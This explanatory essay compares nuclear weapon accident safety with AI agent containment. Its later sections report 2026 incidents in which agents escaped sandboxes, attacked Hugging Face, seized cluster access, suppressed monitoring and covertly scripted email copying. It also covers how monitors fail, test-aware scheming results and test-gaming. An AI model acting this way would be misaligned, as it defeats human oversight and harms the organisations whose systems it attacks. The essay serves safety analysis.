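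Some one-point tests in the 1950s produced unwanted nuclear yields. But the engineers never saw a weapon's own firing system detonate it by mistake, which nearly happened at Goldsboro.

Crashes and laboratory tests both gave incomplete evidence. A crash exposes a weapon to a combination of stresses that nobody would think to stage, but it happens once and often destroys the parts that would explain what happened. Engineers can repeat a laboratory test, but only under conditions they choose. Early one-point tests missed a danger because the testers had started the detonation at the wrong point.

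### Which reforms waited for an accident?

| Date | Reform or warning | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February 1959 | Carlson's survey of weapon safety at Sandia | Analysis of sealed-pit weapons, using data on past accidents |
| From January 1960 | Experiments and refits for one-point safety | A second look at old test results |
| January 1968 | End of airborne alert | The Thule crash, one day earlier |
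| March 1968 | Walske criteria | The Palomares accident and an ambiguous requirement |
| 1968–72 | ENDS | Tests on burned and crushed parts, and earlier accidents |
| November 1974 | Fowler's letter | The same tests |
| Early 1980s | Better fire-fighting at bomber bases | Peurifoy's briefings to the Air Force |

Two of these had mixed origins. The National Security Archive credits Palomares and Thule with triggering the review that produced the Walske criteria. But Walske had taken up the problem in 1967, before Thule, and his limits do not cover the plutonium dispersal that both accidents caused. The accidents probably made a standard easier to adopt, but they did not determine what it required.

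ENDS drew on both accidents and tests. Plummer and Greenwood trace it to two problems. An accident can imitate a deliberate drop, as happened at Goldsboro, and wiring can become unpredictable in a fire, as Sandia's tests showed.

The end of airborne alert, which followed directly from an accident, came fastest. Much of what analysis prompted was new hardware, which was bound to take longer, so it is fairer to compare two restrictions on armed aircraft. Bombs came off airborne bombers within a day of the Thule crash, but the limits on loaded alert aircraft that Fowler requested in his letter took 16 years, and they applied to a different weapon. Engineers could find dangers without waiting for an accident, but the government acted on those findings much more slowly than it did after a crash.

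The work on one-point safety is the main exception. Seven months after Osborne and Sayer's warning, Los Alamos fired its first experiment with the president's approval. The warning may have been easier to believe because some earlier tests had already produced a nuclear yield.

### Design, exposure and luck

At most 22 of the 32 accidents on the official list could have ended in a nuclear explosion. The competing explanations for why none did are modern electrical design, one-point safety, fewer weapons in dangerous places, and luck.

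Modern electrical design explains almost none of the record, because no weapon in the 32 accidents was equipped with ENDS. Only the Damascus accident happened after ENDS weapons entered production, and that missile's warhead had none of the features. ENDS may be excellent, but the evidence for it has to come from tests and physical arguments.

One-point safety has better support. At Palomares, the chemical explosive in two refitted bombs went off, and neither produced a nuclear yield. But one-point safety could not have helped at Goldsboro, where the firing system would have set off all the detonators together.

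Weapons were exposed to far fewer accidents after 1968. The official list has 30 accidents in the 18 years up to and including Thule, and only two in the 12 years after it, one at sea later in 1968 and one at Damascus. According to Elise Rowan's paper on the "perfect record" in the collection *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Minot, 2015), almost all the known close calls with accidental detonation date from the early decades. Some officials had expected more weapons to lead to more accidents. In March 1958, after a mishap at an American air base in Morocco, the diplomat George Vest wrote that the chances of an accident would "naturally increase" as stockpiles filled Western Europe.

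Lower exposure explains why there were few accidents after 1968, but not why the earlier accidents produced no nuclear explosion. One-point safety explains the cases in which the explosive went off directly. In the other cases, the outcome depended on the old electrical switches, which Sandia later found to be unpredictable in fires and crashes, and on some luck.

### The case for luck

Robert McNamara and William Perry, both former defense secretaries, have said that luck helped avoid nuclear disaster. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has developed this idea furthest. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he argues that military and political leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck while scholars have failed to account for it, and that scholarship suffers from a "survivability bias". His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of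 luck* (2017), treats overconfidence in the control of nuclear crises as a danger in itself.

Weiner (2023) describes how the usual story of near misses leads to complacency. People who tell it credit cooler heads and technical safeguards, so they treat each problem as an exception that the country must tolerate for the sake of security. On the other reading, which Weiner takes from Pelopidas, coincidence prevented the disasters.

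Pelopidas and Weiner write mainly about crises and decisions, and the survival argument is weaker for accidents. A nuclear war could have left few historians to write about it, but a single bomb exploding in North Carolina would not have. Some bias remains, though. Carlson expected an accidental explosion to force cuts in the nuclear forces or to be mistaken for an attack. Either way, the country would probably not have kept thousands of weapons on alert for decades afterward, so a record that long would probably exist only if no bomb had gone off.

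We also have only one history to examine. Even if the regime had carried a 30% chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion during the Cold War, the chance of none would have been 70%.

Other countries' records add little evidence. A large accidental explosion would be hard to hide, so probably no nuclear state has had one. But a government can easily keep quiet about a dropped bomb or a burned warhead, so outsiders cannot tell how many accidents ended safely or how close those accidents came to a nuclear explosion. Rowan thinks other countries' safety systems may be less rigorous than the American ones. Pelopidas finds some of the sources of overconfidence particularly acute in France.

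Showing that the United States was lucky takes more than a list of frightening accidents. It requires showing that a small, plausible change would have led to a nuclear explosion, and estimating how often such a change would occur. Schlosser's account of Goldsboro meets the first requirement, since a live wire in the wrong place or a switch already at "arm" would have been enough to cause an explosion. Nobody has met the second. For many other accidents, the public summaries do not record which arming steps the weapon completed, so calling them narrow escapes is as much a guess as calling them successes for the safeguards.

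### The insiders' case

In December 2012 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises nuclear policy, held a one-day workshop on weapon safety and security. The Union's *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013) reports that participants generally "were not greatly concerned" about the safety of existing warheads. One said that safety was "not something I lose sleep over". Participants agreed more readily that security against theft and misuse was a substantial issue. Weaver takes the workshop as a sign that weapon safety is now reasonably mature.

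*Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety & Security* (MacDonald, 2013) summarizes a meeting of about 20 people, including active and retired staff from all three weapons laboratories and officials from the departments that own the weapons. It includes no vote count, and the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous. The summary reports the informed opinion of a small group, many of whom had built or managed the weapons.

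They also had good reasons for their view. By 2012 every American warhead had ENDS, and every weapon carried by aircraft had insensitive high explosive. Neither was true in 1961 or in 1980. Much of the disagreement is therefore about different periods, and one can agree with Schlosser about Goldsboro and with the workshop about the present stockpile.

The remaining disagreement is over how much outsiders can check. Insiders need to show that the barriers, stronglinks and weaklinks would behave as predicted in accidents nobody has staged, and much of the evidence is classified. Rowan points out that the organisations that built, maintain and deploy the weapons also assess them each year, and that such assessors have an interest in finding the risk low. She writes that nobody outside can judge whether the assessments are adequate without fuller information.

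Plummer and Greenwood describe a partial answer. At Sandia, a separate group with its own funding and management reviews each new weapon's safety. The group lists where the design departs from the safety principles, without rating the weapon as good or acceptable. The list gives a sceptical official something specific to ask about. Outside panels also review the weapons, but they depend on the same agencies for access.

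The insiders' case can also weaken over time. Weaver reports that laboratories lost much experience between the early 1990s, when work on new weapons stopped, and the mid-2000s. Engineers on the refurbished W76 warhead had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices. He expects that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps, some of which could force the immediate withdrawal of weapons. One workshop participant said that officials commonly called the system "foolproof" before the Minot flight of 2007, and that the word was coming back into use.

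### Counting steps instead of explosions

With no accidental nuclear explosions to count, analysts can estimate the risk of one from its precursors. They can use probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers also use for nuclear power stations, to estimate how often each step toward detonation has occurred in past accidents and then combine those frequencies.

As with stronglinks, the steps may not be independent. At Goldsboro a single event, the aircraft's break-up, set off most of the arming sequence, so multiplying separate failure rates for the battery, parachute and timer would have made that outcome look very improbable.

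It is simpler to treat everything up to the arm/safe switch as one step and the failure of the switch as a second. As far as the public record shows, one accident out of at most 22 took a sealed-pit weapon through the first step. The result then depends on what one assumes about the switch:

| Assumed chance that the switch fails in such a crash | Chance of a nuclear explosion per accident | Chance of at least one in 22 accidents |
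|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 220 | About 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,200 | About 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220,000 | About 0.01% |

One event in 22 gives a rough estimate of the first step's probability, but there is far less evidence about the second. The switch was exposed to the full firing sequence only once, and it held. A switch that failed half the time would have had an even chance of holding too, and the 3/*n* rule gives no useful bound from a single trial.

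The switch's wider service record helps only a little. Donnell's figure of 25 inadvertent operations over twenty years does not include the number of switches in service. If there were 2,000, an invented figure, and each fault went unnoticed for a month, the chance that a randomly chosen switch was faulty at a given moment would be about one in 19,000. If crews noticed within a day, it would be about one in 580,000, and if they took a year, one in 1,600. Parker Jones, the Sandia safety supervisor, had found that some weapons had flown with the switch already enabled, so the faults were not confined to parked aircraft.

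These figures all describe a switch that was faulty before the crash, and they leave out Jones's other worry, that the crash itself would send current down the wire to the switch. The break-up that starts the firing sequence also tears the wiring, so the two steps are linked. Records from ordinary service contain no data on this link. Only an aircraft breaking up with such bombs on board could provide it.

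The second Goldsboro bomb raises a further difficulty, because its switch ended up with the indicator at "arm" but the contacts unmoved. Hellman, writing about the risk of nuclear war, notes that a cooling pump in a power station has usually either failed or not, whereas a crisis can be more or less severe. Damaged hardware can also fall somewhere between working and failed. Recording the second switch as "held" would leave out the warning from the indicator, and recording it as "failed" would be wrong about the contacts.

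Steps that depend on people are even harder to assess. Rowan cites a published analysis of a Navy procedure that put the chance of an operator's error at one in a million because the operator was "well trained", with no supporting data. At Minot, trained crews skipped or cut short four checks in a row.

Bennett concludes that historical cases are unlikely to yield a clear figure for nuclear risk but may show which paths toward nuclear use deserve more attention. The Goldsboro calculation supports this. It gives no usable probability, but the chance of an explosion rises and falls with whatever chance of failure is assumed for the switch, so the switch was the part to replace first.

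By 2012 the weapons laboratories were building a model to estimate the likelihood and consequences of incidents involving every warhead, in each place it might be from factory to retirement. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the project as one of the first times the Defense Department and the Energy Department's weapons agency had pooled such information. The agency had been working on the model for about two years, and the Defense Department had only recently joined.

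## Which weapon safety principles have counterparts in AI systems?

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they seldom consider weapon safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The works on regulation come closest to engineering, but they mostly draw on the example of the regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

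Of these studies, a 2024 one by Jeffrey Ding comes closest to weapon design. It deals with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. With proposals for similar locks on AI in mind, Ding asked when the United States had managed to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. According to Hatz's summary, he found that sharing complex devices takes close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. This finding is more useful for diplomacy than for engineering the locks.

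Hatz's method may explain part of the gap. The search terms she lists include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and the names of international bodies, but none refers to accidents or weapon safety. Her point that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI also applies to Sandia's four design principles.

### Sandia's method outside weapons

Sandia tried to apply its method to other dangerous systems long before AI safety was a widespread concern. Ekman's *A thematic approach to system safety* describes a process for designing inherently safer systems, which the laboratory refined from its work on detonation safety. Like ENDS, the process relies on basic physics and several principles that support one another. Another Sandia paper, *System safety based on a coordinated principle-based theme*, works through an example resembling the launch of a test rocket, where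 the danger is loss of life. The paper includes a way to judge how safety components would behave in a severe accident when that behavior can't be quantified.

The physical arguments still apply to rockets because, like bombs, they release energy. Computer networks are a harder case. Ganter (1999) applied system safety to them at Sandia in *Managing Errors to Reduce Accidents in High Consequence Networked Information Systems*, examining how hazards ranging from power cuts to hackers get through defences such as firewalls. Unlike the accident conditions on a weapon designer's list, a hacker tries another way in when the first one fails.

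Ganter's hackers were outsiders trying to get in. In 2026, AI systems were searching for a way out.

### The precursors of 2026

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, running commands and using other software. Developers usually train and test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's commands can reach.

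In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their sandboxes during a test of hacking skills. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on very hard problems. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure without any human directing them to.

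OpenAI had already seen what weapon safety specialists would call precursors. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that outage did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI would have benefited from Carlson's 1959 advice to set up one channel for reporting every accident and incident.

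On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The article stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that not all of them were necessarily attacks. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, makes the stronger claim that there were 80 escapes from containment. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported, and an OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Eighty is more than twice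 the number of accidents on the official American list of nuclear weapons accidents, although the two counts define an accident quite differently.

Sandia's principles can apply to what surrounds a model, such as its computers, network connections and permissions. The model itself is a separate problem, because its behaviour comes from training.

### Isolation

The exclusion region in a weapon keeps stray energy away from the few parts that could cause a detonation. A sandbox works in the opposite direction, keeping a model's actions from reaching the outside world. Both barriers need an opening, because a weapon that can't be detonated is useless, and so is an agent that can neither receive data nor deliver results.

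Some of the 2026 AI failures resemble errors in handling nuclear weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found three cases in which its models reached the public internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. The article, by a manager at a security company, distinguishes models that broke through their isolation from models that met no barrier. In the second kind of case, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, while the instructions described the environment as a simulation. This resembles Parker Jones's finding that a bomber had flown with a bomb's arm/safe switch already at "arm". Careful checks before each test can catch an open route, much as they can catch a wrongly set switch.

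A weapon accident has no counterpart to a model that breaks through its isolation, because fire heats whatever it reaches and does not search for a weaker joint when a barrier holds.

In an invented example, a barrier fails on one attempt in a million. A crash counts as one attempt, so the barrier meets the Walske limit for accidents. If a thousand AI agents each make a thousand random attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get through. Capable agents would do better, because they stop trying what has failed and can tell one another what has worked.

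An October experiment seems to have produced this behaviour on a small scale. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog post by AndreyEx, describes it second-hand from a report by the news site BleepingComputer. The research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation whose maths benchmark featured in the task. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents noticed and went back to the real one. When their direct access was cut off, the agents tried other routes. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, but Epoch could not confirm this.

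The order never to stop makes this an extreme case. But OpenAI found that its July agents also rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

The value of stronger barriers is disputed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack and told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that concentrating on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen a sandbox, she said, but their agents will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes anyway. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments, several layers of isolation, and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after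 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company acknowledged that these agents had escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, and said it had repaired the weaknesses they used. It also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that take more effort, and it does not cover the next model.

Taking an AI agent offline removes a connection instead of strengthening a barrier. It resembles carrying a bomb's nuclear capsule in a separate case, as some early designs did, because an agent cannot use a connection that does not exist, however capable it is. If "offline" is only a setting on shared computers, though, someone can get the setting wrong. Isolation also conflicts with readiness, as it did for weapons. Commercial agents are useful because they can reach their customers' email, files and websites,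 so a developer who keeps a model offline during training has to connect it in order to sell it.

### Incompatibility

A stronglink opens only for a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and the weapon does not store that pattern. The nearest AI practice is to require an approval that the agent cannot issue. A person outside the system authorises a particular action, and the computer that would carry it out does so only after verifying the approval.

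In July, an agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorisation and went ahead, and nothing checked whether the authorisation was valid. Any agent could have posted that message, just as any source of the right voltage could have turned the switch at Goldsboro. But Goldsboro at least had a switch, while the only safeguard at that point in July was the agent's own idea of what counted as permission, which another agent could change.

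The permissive action link, which requires a secret code, is a closer model for a lock on an AI agent than the stronglink. Stronglinks are designed to withstand accidents such as fire, but an agent could learn how the lock works and open it. The code has to be stored where the agent cannot reach it, because an agent that can read its own approval key is like a bomb that stores the unique signal needed to open its stronglinks.

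Guessing is also a bigger problem for a lock on an AI system than for one on a weapon. A crash might produce one random guess at a stronglink's 24-step pattern. By AndreyEx's account, the agents in the October experiment sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a test page that Epoch had set up. If each request had been a random guess at such a pattern, the chance of hitting the right one would have been about one in 460. A lock on an AI system would therefore need the stronglink's rule of locking permanently after one wrong step.

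Human approval of an AI agent's actions differs from a weapon's lock in how often it is needed. A crew arms a bomb once, if ever, while an agent may take thousands of steps in a day. Someone who has to approve every step will soon approve them without looking, as the crews at Minot passed missiles they had not inspected. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need approval, and an agent can still do harm through actions that don't.

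Another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, shows how hard that choice is. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions contributed. If an agent already has permission to send email, no lock on the account would stop such copying, because proper and improper messages need the same permission. A stronglink, by contrast, only has to distinguish an order to arm the weapon from everything else.

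### Inoperability

A weaklink fails permanently, and before the barrier does. The equivalent for an AI system is taking away the agent's access, credentials or computing power when it crosses a boundary. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July activity and restricted researchers' access to it.

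OpenAI responded much too late to win anything like the thermal race, in which a weapon's weak link must fail before its strong link does. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's own staff and software agents detected and stopped them there. OpenAI began to stop the tests only after its alert on 19 July. In September, an agent in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The company then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. Stan also reports that American lawmakers were already pressing for AI "kill switches".

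OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company eventually wants shutdown to happen without a person, which would make it more like a weaklink, such as a capacitor that melts in a fire whether or not anyone notices the fire.

Automatic shutdown still needs a trigger. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight about this incident.

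An agent may also be able to interfere with the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. According to Boone, the California complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In a weapon, a local hot spot can defeat a stronglink while the weaklink stays cool, but this happens by chance, whereas an agent could interfere with its monitor on purpose.

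Computing power is an agent's closest counterpart to the capacitor in a weapon, since no agent can act without it. But the developer can withdraw computing power only while the developer controls the computers. In July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this to the Hindustan Times summit as losing control of "a big chunk" of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI did not put it that strongly, but a developer can't rely on being able to cut off agents that administer the cluster they run on, and it is even less able to cut off agents running on somebody else's computers.

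A closer counterpart to a weaklink would be access that expires every few minutes unless a service out of the agent's reach renews it. If the monitoring failed or the connection broke, the agent would lose access even if nobody had noticed a problem. But faults in the renewal service would also cut off access during legitimate work, so customers would see more failures, the equivalent of duds.

### Independence

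Since July, OpenAI has been building network controls meant to prevent a single breach from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks. That is a sensible aim, but independence in Brewer's sense requires more, because layers that must be breached separately can still fail from the same cause.

In July, one decision about how to run a test removed several layers of protection at once, a common-cause failure like the one at Minot. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. Its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the test either. The company later found that using the instructions and software of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100.

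The AI agent is another common cause of failure. Lightning can damage two switches in different ways, but an agent can also use what it learns from one safeguard to attack another.

A third cause is that developers increasingly rely on AI models to check other models, largely because people cannot read everything that agents write. The investigators from METR and Redwood had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They depended heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this. One way to guard against a dishonest or mistaken checker is to use several, and an old experiment on ordinary software is relevant to this approach.

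John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Engineers had hoped that programs written separately would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote would almost always be right. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on two cases eight failed at once. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

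The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold for other programs. A second program can still help, but the experiment shows that separate authorship is weak evidence of independence. AI models are less separate than those students were, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, the type of AI that most agents use. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues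 (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved, and that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher marks to models that resemble it.

These studies used older models than the ones in the 2026 incidents, and they measured wrong exam answers rather than missed warning signs, so 60% is not an estimate of the chance that two monitors will miss the same attack. But shared failures matter for monitors as they do for stronglinks. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 will get past both, but if half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, one in 200 will.

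Models can also influence each other, unlike stronglinks. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, and a monitor that reads an agent's messages might pick up a goal in the same way. Some agents in July refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so influence is not certain, but relying on agents to resist it would be risky.

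Brewer's remedy for failures with a common cause was to use safeguards that work in different ways. This suggests that a second AI monitor may be the least useful safeguard to add to the first. A missing network connection or an expiring permission does not depend on any model's judgement, so there is no particular reason to expect that whatever fools the monitor would defeat it too.

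## Can assurance by design work when behaviour is trained?

A missing network connection restrains an AI agent however the model behind it behaves. But a useful agent needs some connections, and what it does through them depends on the model. Weapon designers faced a similar difficulty when they put a door in the barrier around the detonators. They could justify trusting the door because of several facts about weapons:

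- A weapon is inert. It detonates only if particular parts receive a particular kind of energy, and for almost its whole life it should do nothing at all.
- The unwanted event has a sharp definition, a release of nuclear energy greater than that from four pounds of TNT, and instruments can measure it.
- The parts that prevent it are few and passive, so engineers can study each one closely.
- Physics predicts how those parts behave. A plastic melts at the same temperature in any fire.
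- Engineers can burn and crush samples to check the predictions.

### What developers don't know about their own models

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions controlled by billions of numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. Training gradually adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and later so that it scores higher on tasks and in conversations. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the general shape of the network, but they don't write the rules it ends up following. They can reproduce every multiplication exactly, yet they have no equivalent of a melting point to predict how the network will respond to an input nobody has tried.

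A model is as inert as a weapon while no computer is running it. When it is running, helpful and harmful behaviour come through the same channel, because the model turns text into more text or into commands. A stronglink can stay shut for thirty years and still do its job, but an agent that does nothing is safe but useless, so its safeguards have to tell good actions from bad ones whenever it is running.

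The bad actions are also hard to define, and no single threshold like four pounds of TNT covers them all. Deleting a folder may be exactly what its owner asked for, or it may be sabotage. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in safety-critical systems, write in their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that correctness is not easy to specify or check for general-purpose systems. They add that some harms involve no malfunction, as when a model gives a correct answer to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

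No one has found a small region of a network that its safety depends on, as a warhead's safety depends on its exclusion region. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advised engineers at NASA to plan for validation from the beginning. They argued that reliability analysis is feasible only if a system has few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Sandia followed a similar rule when it chose parts simple enough to predict. Training optimises a network's scores, and nothing in the process keeps the number of interactions between its components low.

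Destroying samples is easier for AI than for weapons, because a developer can copy a model exactly and for almost nothing. But the possible inputs are practically unlimited. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different messages that are only 20 entries long. Most are gibberish, but even those can trigger an unwanted response.

Weapon engineers never tested every possible accident either. They tested conditions harsher than any they expected and assumed that a part that survived them would also survive milder ones. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this reasoning fails for software because it assumes a system responds smoothly to some stress, such as heat or load. Software usually fails because of a particular, unobvious combination of events, so a program that survives a heavy load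 may still fail on a light one. The same problem seems to apply to AI models that take text as input, because it is hard to think of a scale, like temperature, that would rank one paragraph as a harsher test than another.

### How much testing would be enough?

Without known physics, developers have to rely much more on testing. Engineers had studied the limits of testing ordinary software long before current AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered uses including aircraft controls, nuclear reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. They examined a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an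 average of 114 years to see one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems on civil aircraft. That limit isn't absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Engineers had hoped to do better by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

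Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, its chance of running another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours already run without failure.

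One way around this is to start with a well-founded opinion. In their example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe before testing that the system can run for a million. Sandia's engineers had a well-founded opinion about stronglinks and capacitors because they knew the physics.

An AI developer's strongest prior evidence may be that its earlier models turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer that has released ten models without a disaster would have about a 92% chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. Even that figure assumes the eleventh model resembles the others, but developers usually release a new model because it can do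 more.

### A worked example for an AI agent

Consider an agent that handles a million tasks a day for all its customers together, with each task taking ten minutes. These figures are invented. If the developer wants to expect no more than one disastrous action a year, the agent may go wrong on no more than one task in 365 million. To test it, the developer runs 10,000 copies day and night, which complete 1.44 million tasks a day. By the 3/*n* rule, these are the numbers of clean tasks that would support various limits with 95% confidence:

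| Highest permitted rate of disastrous actions | Test tasks without a single one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Half an hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 2.1 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years |

An AI developer could run enough trials over a weekend to support a failure probability of one in a million, Walske's limit for accidents. Butler and Finelli recognised this kind of exception, though they thought few real-time systems were like this. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only about 16 days of testing to support one in a billion.

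The once-a-year target is much harder to meet, and faster computers only partly solve the problem. The test always has to cover three years' worth of the agent's work, so the test must get larger as people use the agent more.

Someone must also decide whether each of the 1.1 billion tasks ended well. At five minutes each, the review would take about 45,000 people a full year. Software could do it instead, but then a clean result depends on what the software can detect. If it misses half of all disastrous actions at random, the true limit is twice the calculated one. The test sets no limit on any kind of disaster that the software never detects.

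The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment can't be calculated from its reliability in another, and that the same operating system may be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. Customers will use an agent in ways its testers did not imagine, and a few will search for inputs that make it misbehave.

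Any adjustment to the model's parameters can alter behaviour beyond what the developer meant to change, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero with each new version. At 2.1 years per version, testing would probably take longer than the product stays in use.

### Tests that the model can recognise

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would outside one. A capacitor melts whether the fire is an accident or an experiment, but an AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

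Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran into this while working with OpenAI on a way to make models more honest. Their method trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. The researchers then tried the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and gave them opportunities to lie, sabotage work or underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports how often the models acted covertly, and how often their written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested:

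| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell sharply, but the models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested. Counterfactual tests on o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may come from the models recognising the test.

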